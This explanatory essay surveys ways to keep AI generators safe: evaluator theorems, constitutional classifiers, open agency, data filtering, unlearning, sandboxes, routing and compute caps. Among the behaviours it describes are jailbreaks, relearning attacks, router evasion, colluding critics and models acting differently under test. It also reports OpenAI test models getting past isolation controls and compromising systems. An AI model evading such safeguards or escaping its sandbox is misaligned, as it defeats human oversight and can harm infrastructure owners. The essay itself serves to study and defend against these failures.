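The main result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit over the whole period of use, even with the guardrail in place. The ideal posterior serves as the judge of this. The theorem states that at every step of training

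probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R and C are defined by grouping all possible Predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group at the random starting point. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. After training, the dangerous share of each group is therefore at most C × R, and so is the share across all groups. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were 10¹² instead, the bound would be 1 and would offer no protection.

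The case for a small R is that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users for them to be seriously harmed. If 1% of Predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

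Independence is doubtful, though. A Predictor that underrates the danger of flattery might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and the share of such Predictors could be much closer to 1%. Similarly, the paper's appendix allows that dangerous Predictors would be less rare if their errors lie in directions where the training loss barely changes.

The case for a small C relies on consequence-invariant training, which doesn't favour dangerous Predictors for being dangerous and so could concentrate on them only by accident. This seems the more convincing half of the argument, but accidental concentration may still be large. Nobody can calculate R or C for a real system. Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

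The safety case also needs the ideal posterior to be safe when it operates behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time does not guarantee this. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09, and the increases add up, the odds rise about 8,100-fold even though no answer reaches the threshold of 0.1.

Bengio and colleagues state several other limits. They list requirements for labelling the data but give no algorithm for doing it. This gap is large because the rest of the argument depends on a person or another AI system deciding which records count as fact. They also leave open how to define H, and say that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several Predictors.

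The paper reports no experiments, and its Predictor would not start from an existing language model. The theorem therefore supports a way of building evaluators, but it does not show whether evaluators in use today are safe.

### Constitutional Classifiers: narrow competence

Safety classifiers are much narrower evaluators that only need to recognise particular kinds of dangerous content. Developers use them to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain, so someone could use it to get help with every step of a dangerous project.

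*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to block information about weapons of mass destruction. It starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what content is permitted or restricted. For instance, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of examples of both kinds, which are translated, rephrased and used to train the classifiers. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another scores the reply as it is generated and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, developers change the rules and generate new examples.

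Anthropic invited outside testers to attack an early prototype. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, but none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product. An improved version, which was not part of that human test, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to below 5%.

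A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested newer designs with human attackers and measured refusals on real traffic. They replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the prompt. They then added a first stage that uses little computing time, examines every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The first stage can be oversensitive because its false alarms add some computing time but don't cause refusals.

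In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. Such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the final decision combined the two scores.

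| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much clearer than the gain in protection. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the older design, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If the final system had been only as secure as the older one, and each attempt had the same small chance of success, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The test questions and rewards also changed between some rounds.

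Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the reward programme did find some for the two-stage system without the probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. It is therefore safer to say that these classifiers make attacks difficult than that they make them impossible.

A refusal rate of 0.05% can still mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose ten in every million conversations are dangerous, and the classifier catches all of them. At that rate it refuses 500 conversations per million, so 490 of the refusals, or 98%, are false. In the 2025 tests, false refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so they mainly affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about the subject.

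These results favour having a weaker evaluator oversee a stronger generator. In the 2025 tests, classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But each classifier began as a general language model, even though it was used for a narrow task. Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones consistently resisted attacks better, so a more capable evaluator still helped even when the task was narrow.

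### The open agency model: separate roles

Eric Drexler's open agency model divides the work without limiting what any component knows. Drexler contrasts it with a unitary agent, a single system that plans and acts to achieve its own goals. In an open agency, generative models propose many different plans, a variety of critics help people choose between them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan through limited tasks with budgets and deadlines. The model suits large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler accepts a unitary agent for driving a car, which requires quick decisions by one system.

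An extremely capable model could fill any of these roles. Drexler expects safety to come from the relationships between roles. Planners have to write their plans down, because other components must carry them out, and critics can reject a plan that is poorly explained. A system that only proposes plans has no authority to carry them out, and one that carries out a task can't extend its own budget. People can also replace one component without changing the goals of a single dominant agent. One reader compared this to Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials have fixed duties and limited authority.

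Critics replied that the comparison is unfair to unitary agents, which could also have budgets, written plans and human approval. Any written plan may be deceptive, so overseers would still need to examine what happened inside the model that produced it. A system can also behave badly even when its parts don't. Corporations of decent people sometimes do harm, and ant colonies pursue goals that are very hard to change. Separating roles would also achieve little if the components colluded, for example if critic models approved dangerous plans from models with similar aims.

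Another objection is that choosing between finished plans conveys very little about what people want. Picking the best of four billion plans provides 32 bits of information, while a plan for a serious project contains many thousands. Nearly all of the plan's content comes from the generator, and the evaluators have little influence on it. The critic who raised this objection suggested giving feedback during the work. With 1,000 plans, one final choice provides about 10 bits, while 500 comparisons between pairs could provide up to 500. But this also gives the generator many more chances to learn what the evaluators wrongly approve of, so the extra influence is useful only if their judgement is good.

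Separating the roles is still useful despite the objections, since a patch writer that can't approve its own work is clearly safer than one that can. But the objections show that the benefit depends on how good the critics are. Drexler's model also leaves open how critics should judge work whose quality is hard to define, such as a marketing campaign or a political message.

### Judging open-ended harm

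A classifier for chemical weapons can be narrow because people have already decided what it should look for, but they haven't done this for most harms. Suppose a patch makes a hospital's booking system faster by deleting appointments that nobody has confirmed within a day. The code may pass every test and contain no security flaw. To see the danger, a reviewer has to know that some patients are too ill to answer messages and that missing an appointment can be serious. Reviewing another patch might require knowledge of tax law or of how a port schedules its cranes.

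A designer could build a separate narrow evaluator for each domain, but another component would have to decide which evaluators a patch needs. It would need to recognise that a booking system raises medical questions, which takes considerable general knowledge. Harms that nobody anticipated would have no evaluator.

Another option is to narrow the generator's task until a narrow evaluator can check all of it. If the patch writer may change only how a list is sorted, the reviewer can check that the new version always returns the same items in the right order, without knowing what the list is for. When the task can't be narrowed, the evaluator probably needs broad competence, and the reasons to trust it have to come from its role and training.

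### Evaluators that share mistakes

A developer who can't fully trust one evaluator may use several, but this helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad patches. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 1%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, so the second reviewer catches fewer than half of the patches the first one missed.

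Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for accuracy. In a simplified version, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 95%, that is 13 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.72. The full measure also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how much probability they assign to each option.

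Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as capability increased. This weakens the case for having one strong general-purpose model check another, since both may overlook the same harm.

Adding an evaluator that uses different evidence may help more than adding another similar one. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe, which reads the protected model's activations, with two classifiers that read text. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the two classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the better classifier's. Combining the probe with that classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose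 the best weights for each combination using the test data, which may make the results look better than they are, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier. The probe was trained on the same kind of examples as the classifiers, so its errors probably differed because it read activations instead of text.

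## Restricting what the generator knows and may do

A developer who doubts that the evaluator will catch every bad output can restrict the generator so that it is capable of fewer dangerous outputs. The available methods each limit one of three properties: autonomy (how far a system can act without a person's approval), generality (the range of subjects and tasks it can handle), or intelligence (how well it performs in a given field).

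AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but it takes no actions and can do little else. A robotic lawn mower works alone, but it is neither general nor intelligent. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be both autonomous and intelligent, but it would pose very little risk of escaping human control because it could only drive. It might crash, but it couldn't copy its software to another computer or talk its owner out of a repair.

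Systems that are general, intelligent and autonomous are the hardest to control. Generality gives a system options its designers never considered for getting around a restriction, intelligence makes those options likely to work, and autonomy lets the system use them before anyone notices. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument for removing goals. But each property is a matter of degree, and limiting one does not prevent every harm, since a chatbot with no autonomy can still explain how to make a weapon.

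### Distilling a learner and metering its knowledge

The most thorough plan for limiting generality is that of Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. It assumes that developers already have AI systems that can build better AI systems, and that nobody understands how they work inside. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description of something, in this case a learning program. The plan has four steps:

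1. **Distil.** An existing AI system rewrites a learning system to make it as small as possible. The small version must still pass tests in many subjects after taking suitable courses in them. Facts take up space and the courses supply them, so the smallest learner has little reason to contain any.
2. **Meter.** The developer copies the learner and teaches each copy one specialism from material that people have audited. One copy might study aircraft structures and another circuit design.
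3. **Trim.** A second, optional distillation removes whatever the specialist's job doesn't require, which can include the ability to learn.
4. **Restart.** Every task begins from the same saved state, or checkpoint, so the specialist can't build up a picture of the world from the tasks it receives.

Drexler compares the distilled learner to an infant, who can learn any language but starts without a vocabulary. Nobody could work out the words of Chinese, the events of history, or most of biology from general principles, so a learner that never receives these facts can't know them.

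Metering puts a firm limit on how much a specialist can learn about the outside world from a course. A one-megabyte course, for example, contains at most eight million bits. But a specialist can draw many conclusions from a few facts, and Drexler warns that inferences from informal knowledge about the world may be "extraordinarily hard to judge".

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) demonstrates the problem in language models. After training on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, a model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. A model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased. The first model needed the geography it already knew, and a metered learner without that knowledge would have failed. This supports Drexler's plan to start from almost nothing, but it weakens the case for methods that remove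 one subject from a model that knows all the others.

Drexler also warns about combining specialists. A narrow specialist solves only part of most problems, so developers will want to connect several. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one component communicates with the user, another writes a formal specification, and others generate and evaluate designs. Companies and economies show that specialists can achieve almost anything together, so components that are safe individually could form a risky system. Drexler says the techniques can't ensure safety by themselves. Testing each specialist separately would miss risks that come from combining them, so developers would also have to test the assembled system, including on tasks outside its intended job.

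A system that forgets every task when it restarts will repeat its mistakes. As a partial remedy, Drexler proposes a catalogue of finished designs that the system can consult. A larger uncertainty is whether anyone could build the distilled learner. Today's language models acquire much of their ability to learn new tasks from the same text they learn facts from, and it is unclear how far the two can be separated.

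Drexler later relied less on keeping the generator ignorant. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a system with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. Translation, for example, improves when the translator knows a lot about the world. Safety then depends on the generator's task rather than its knowledge, as in Drexler's open agency model.

### Filtering the training data

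A simpler way to keep a generator ignorant of one subject is to leave that subject out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They focused on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change.

Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier checks the rest and removes any it labels dangerous. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

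O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering the data. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing on questions about dangerous biology when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

An ordinary multiple-choice test might not have shown this success, because a model can score well by spotting patterns in the options. On the standard test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A developer needs a test without such questions to find out whether a filter has failed.

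The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is over ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training could withstand, but it is still not much computation. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such an attack would cost less than $100 for someone who already had the text. Good text may cost much more, as the dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to create. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to collect the dangerous material.

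Much of that material is public for viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral sequences from the training data of protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. The filtered models gained as much from greater size as the unfiltered ones on proteins from other organisms, but only 36% as much on viral proteins. Training on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

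The damage also varied widely between viruses, which the average doesn't show. Most of it was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions about the influenza family hardly changed. A developer worried about influenza would have received almost no protection despite the good average result.

### Filtering words, and the evaluator it needs

Removing whole documents also removes harmless text and can leave dangerous sentences in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject.

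The effect grew with model size. With token filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. With filtering of whole documents, it needed only about 30 times as much. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects.

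Rathi and Radford found that filtering a subject out of a model's training data by token removal made it easier to train the model to refuse questions about that subject. After the same refusal training, a model filtered for medical content refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing more questions on other subjects. The filtered model could apparently recognise unfamiliar material, but it was worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer would probably have difficulty getting it to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease.

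The filter is itself an evaluator. Rathi and Radford's classifier had only 224 million parameters, but it learned from labels produced with much stronger models than those they were training. They point out that such stronger models become harder to find as the generator grows. A developer of the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to label its training data. Small labelling errors also weakened the filter considerably. Removing more text can compensate, but it somewhat reduces performance in other subjects.

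Filtering has other drawbacks that are harder to measure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether filtering can work where dangerous and useful abilities overlap, as in computer security. A model that writes patches but was not trained on text about an attack is less likely to carry out that attack, but also less likely to fix the flaw that allows it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise facts, which come from relatively few documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

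The loss of data may also matter more in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examined quality filters when computing power was plentiful and text was scarce. Large models benefited even from documents whose words had been shuffled. Safety filters have a different purpose, but this suggests that discarding 8% of the documents could hurt performance more as developers run out of text.

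### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. One widely used method, RMU, continues training until text on the unwanted subject produces random internal activity, while activity for other text stays about the same. It takes much less compute than training a new model on filtered data, but the knowledge comes back easily.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared several methods on models with about a billion parameters, again using medicine as the unwanted subject. In the paper's own method, suppression, the model trains normally on filtered documents, but after every 50 steps it takes one step that makes it worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much each method increased the model's loss on exam questions. A higher loss means the model assigned lower probability to the right answers. The last column shows how much medical text the model needed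 to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology | Tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

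Before any relearning, the unlearned model showed the least medical knowledge, yet it needed only 1.5 times as much text to catch up as a model with filtering alone. The suppressed model needed 20 times as much. This is a large improvement, but two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text in the model's original training. These figures can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in the biology experiment, which measured answers to test questions in larger models.

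*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a possible reason for the fragility. Unlearning mainly changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, the directions in which they vary most, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to minor components last longer, so the paper proposes a method that targets them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that several groups have also recovered the knowledge without retraining, by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language.

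Further training can even restore the knowledge by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not have this effect on the filtered models. A company that trained a patch-writing model on its own code after unlearning might therefore restore the dangerous knowledge without noticing.

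A developer can check whether unlearning removed a model's knowledge of a subject by comparing how fast that model and one trained on filtered data learn the subject. If the unlearned model learns much faster, the knowledge was probably still there. A low test score isn't enough to show that the knowledge is gone, and the developer would have to repeat the comparison after every update.

Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not. Using both methods protected against more kinds of attack than either alone, though no combination withstood an attack that retrained the model and then supplied the passage with the question.

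### Sandboxes and permissions

A generator that can search the web can look up much of what a filter removed, so limits on knowledge depend partly on limits on autonomy. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a system can work without affecting anything outside. For example, a patch writer might get a copy of the program on a separate machine, with no network connection and no access to customer data. It can break anything there, but only the finished patch leaves the machine, and only after the reviewer has read it.

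Permissions limit what the system can do outside a sandbox. The usual principle is least privilege, which means granting only the access the current task requires. For instance, the patch writer could have read access to one project for one hour and need a person's approval to delete anything. Drexler would also restrict the form of the output, so that an engineering system could return only designs and specifications. This would make it harder for the system to pass on a persuasive message, although a design can still contain a hidden flaw.

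Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read private files and also send email can leak the files. Developers therefore have to review an agent's permissions as a set and consider what it can get other systems to do. An agent without network access may be able to write a script that another program later runs with access.

The main drawback of these restrictions is that they make the generator less useful. A patch writer without a network connection can't download a missing library or read the latest documentation. Approvals also take time. If an agent makes 1,000 requests a day, 5% of them need approval, and each takes two minutes to review, someone spends 100 minutes a day on them. People who approve nearly every request may stop reading them carefully, and their approval then provides little protection.

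To find out whether a sandbox has failed, the developer needs records that the agent can't change. A log on a separate machine can show attempts to reach forbidden addresses. The developer can also plant decoy passwords. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so any use is a warning. An empty log is weaker evidence, since the agent may have found a route that the log doesn't cover. It is therefore worth having a skilled tester or a more capable model try to escape the sandbox before the agent starts work.

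### Artificial stupidity

Limits on intelligence can apply to the machine itself. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose giving a generally capable machine roughly human limits, so that people can still manage it. Video games already do something similar when computer-controlled enemies deliberately miss their first shot. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend several limits:

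- **Storage:** about 10 megabytes. They call more than 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the machine could then keep roughly the whole text of English Wikipedia.
- **Working memory:** two or three pointers to items in long-term storage, since people can hold only about seven items in mind.
- **Speed:** slower access to memory than a person has, a delay of about a tenth of a second for a complex image, and more time for decisions with more uncertainty between the options.
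- **Computing power:** no more operations per second than a human brain, for which they cite an upper estimate of 10¹⁷.

The 10-gigabyte ceiling would allow too much in a current language model. At four bits per parameter, the 6.9-billion-parameter models in the biology experiment need only about 3.5 gigabytes, and the unfiltered one had still learned a good deal of the biology that worried its developers. The 10-megabyte limit would work, but it would leave room for only about 20 million parameters, which is probably too few for a useful general-purpose model with today's methods.

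The limit on computing power hardly restricts such a model. A 6.9-billion-parameter model needs roughly 14 billion operations per token, so at 10¹⁷ operations per second it could produce about seven million tokens per second, roughly a million times as fast as a person reads. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that a limit on operations is insufficient, because evolution may not have found the most efficient methods, so a machine could do more than a human brain with the same number of operations. They add that a machine working at human speed might still think better than any human.

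The limits also apply to one machine at a time, so a thousand copies could still work together. Repeated sampling can get around a cap on capacity. A machine with internet access might rent more computing power, so the hardware limits depend on a working sandbox. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would forbid the machine to rewrite its own code, and they expect a human-level machine to lack the skill to persuade people to do the rewriting. This seems optimistic, since ordinary people often persuade others to break rules.

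Another suggestion is to build human biases into the generator. The planning fallacy, which leads people to underestimate how long a project will take, would supposedly prevent the generator from planning a successful takeover. But people have this bias and still carry out frauds and coups. A biased generator would also make more mistakes in ordinary work, and the evaluator would have to catch them.

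Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a machine under all these limits might not be generally intelligent. If it were, a developer could test the limits by comparing it with skilled people on many tasks, with all the copies, time and tools it would have when deployed. A result far above human level on any dangerous task would show that the limits had failed. A low result would be less conclusive, because the machine might do better with different instructions.

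### Matching the model to the task

Many tasks don't need the most capable model. A small model can correct a spelling mistake in an error message, leaving a stronger one to handle a bug that appears only when two users save at once. Using the smaller model where it is good enough saves money and reduces risk, and its mistakes are usually easier for the evaluator to catch.

A developer can also use a weaker model where strong help would be dangerous. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This gives an innocent user at least some help instead of a refusal, and it leaves the stronger model's knowledge available for other requests, which filtering would not.

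Sending dangerous-looking requests to a weaker model affects some users more than others. Suppose the strong model succeeds on 80% of requests and the weak one on 60%, and the system sends 2% of requests to the weak model. The overall success rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points, but for a security engineer whose requests all look dangerous, it falls by 20 points.

The component that chooses between the models, called a router, is another evaluator that can make mistakes. If it misses 5% of dangerous requests and its misses are independent, someone who rephrases a request 50 times has a 92% chance of getting it to the strong model at least once. A user can also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, so a router that evaluates each request separately may send every part to the strong model. Tracking a user's earlier requests would help with both problems, though it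 raises privacy concerns.

A developer can test a router by mixing in requests whose correct destination is known and recording which model answers each one. The weaker model also needs testing, because routing achieves nothing if that model is capable enough to help with the dangerous task. Routing can fail in this way even when the router works correctly, for example after the developer upgrades the weaker model.

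Routing works only while the developer runs the models. Rathi and Radford suggest a related arrangement for closed models, in which the public gets a filtered version and trusted users get a fully capable one. The developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently instead of training the second version from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users a filtered model that can consult a restricted database. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, which weakens filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models but is useful here because the developer controls who can supply that information. Both arrangements depend on identifying trusted users correctly, and an attacker who stole a trusted user's account would get the same access.

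## The case for and against capping general capability

Filters, sandboxes and routers deal with dangers that somebody has already thought of. A cap on general capability could also limit the dangers nobody has thought of. The argument for one has four steps:

1. General capability brings abilities that nobody tested for.
2. Developers can validate an evaluator only against generators up to some level of strength.
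3. Above that level, they don't know its error rate.
4. Capability should therefore rise only as fast as developers can show that evaluation is keeping up.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain how AI differs from most engineering. Engineers design an aircraft's control system to a specification, and the same input always produces the same output. A language model learns to predict text, and its developers discover what else it can do only after training it. Some behaviour appears only in tests that resemble real use, and a new prompt or further training can change it.

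The second step is consistent with the experiments, in which evaluators usually accepted more of a generator's mistakes when the generator was stronger. The third step is only that the error rate is unknown, so the rate may be no worse. The conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that undetected failures would do more harm than waiting.

In practice, a cap also can't simply forbid training stronger generators, because developers need them to test evaluators. It can limit how much stronger each new generator is and what that generator may do before testing finishes. Even the testing carries some risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face,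 a company that hosts AI models.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that safe development depends on: building more capable systems safely, judging how risky they are, and holding back when necessary. In these terms, a cap uses restraint to make up for slow progress in judging risk.

### Stunting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses "stunting" to mean limiting a system's intellectual faculties or the information it can access, for example by running an AI on slow hardware with little memory. He discusses it alongside other ways of controlling what a system can do, such as confining it or setting tripwires that shut it down at signs of danger.

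It is difficult to choose how much to stunt a system. If it is stunted too little, it may be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, but stunting it too much leaves just ordinary software. Withholding information is also unreliable, because of the inferences Drexler warned about.

Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary supplement to alignment. Capping a generator's capability does not remove any bad goals it has, and those goals become dangerous once somebody lifts the cap. The four-step argument is compatible with this view because its cap lasts only until evaluation catches up.

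### A release rule

Suppose a company's generator writes 10,000 patches a week and 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. The company's evaluator misses 5% of the harmful patches, so it accepts 5 a week. The company then upgrades to a more capable generator that writes harmful patches at the same rate, but the evaluator misses 20% of them, so it now accepts 20 a week.

If the new generator wrote fewer harmful patches, the upgrade could still be an improvement. At a 20% false acceptance rate, 5 patches would get through if 0.25% of all patches were harmful, so any smaller share would leave the company better off. A release rule should therefore limit the product

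outputs × harmful share × false acceptance rate

and not the false acceptance rate alone.

How high a rate would justify waiting depends on what the upgrade is worth and how much damage a harmful patch does. Let B be the weekly value of the upgrade and H the average cost of a harmful patch that gets through. With 100 harmful patches a week, releasing the upgrade is worthwhile only if the new false acceptance rate is below

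5% + B/(100H)

The table uses an invented value of $5,000 a week for B.

| Average cost of a harmful patch | Highest acceptable rate | Decision at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 55% | Release |
| $1,000 | 10% | Wait |
| $100,000 | 5.05% | Wait |

The break-even cost at a 20% rate is about $333 per patch. In the second row, each week of waiting gives up $5,000 of benefit and avoids $15,000 of damage. These amounts are the same every week, so under the rule the wait ends only when the evaluator improves or the generator writes fewer harmful patches. A company that waits without working on either has capped its generator permanently.

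The company also has to allow for measurement error. If the evaluator misses 3 of 60 harmful test patches, the measured miss rate is 5%, but a true rate of about 12% is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. That exceeds the 10% limit in the second row. If the evaluator misses 15 of 300, the measured rate is the same, but the highest plausible rate is below 8%. Someone also has to know which test patches are harmful, which gets harder as the generator improves.

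No test of this kind could be large enough for a catastrophic harm, because the acceptable number of failures is close to zero. A developer would want some assurance that the generator can't cause the harm at all.

### Caps on training compute

A law or treaty needs a measure that outsiders can check. Training compute is the simplest, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For language models a common estimate is

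operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this estimate, training took about 2.3 × 10²² operations for each model in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment and about 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk |
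| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents |
| Treaty proposed by MIRI in 2025 | 10²⁴ | A ban, with monitoring of training runs above 10²² |

The two laws impose duties on developers but don't set a cap. MIRI's treaty would set one low enough to have prohibited Llama 3.1 70B.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold on training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after 27 months a developer could reach with 10²⁴ operations what once took 10²⁵. The plausible range is about 5 to 14 months per halving, so the same tenfold reduction could take 17 to 47 months. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would cover smaller and smaller developers.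 MIRI's proposal would also restrict research on more efficient algorithms, which is far harder to monitor than a data centre. A threshold on training compute also doesn't restrict a weak model that makes many attempts at each task.

Compute caps can also apply to research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors verify the disclosures, and that a rule limit the share going to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Better algorithms should weaken this cap less than they weaken a limit on a single training run, because the cap also reduces the resources for finding them. But auditors would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research,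 and plenty of work could count as either.

### Capability tests and arguments from inability

A capability test measures what a cap is meant to limit. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. Under the company's rules, the result meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards before release, but it did not trigger a limit on capability.

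A developer can also use tests in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues describe such a case as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. In one type, called an inability argument, the developer argues that the system is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. Lee and colleagues cite a template that Goemans and colleagues developed for cyberattacks.

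For the patch writer, an inability case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the model can't carry out an attack on a hospital network.
- **Argument:** an attack requires finding a way in, gaining control and avoiding detection, and a model that fails at any one of these can't complete it.
- **Evidence:** the model solved none of 60 test tasks on gaining control, even with expert help and good tools.

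If the 60 tasks are representative, the model's success rate on such tasks is probably below 5%. But an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed, and real networks may be easier than the test tasks. The attacker might also do the difficult step without the model. Test results are also weaker evidence if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

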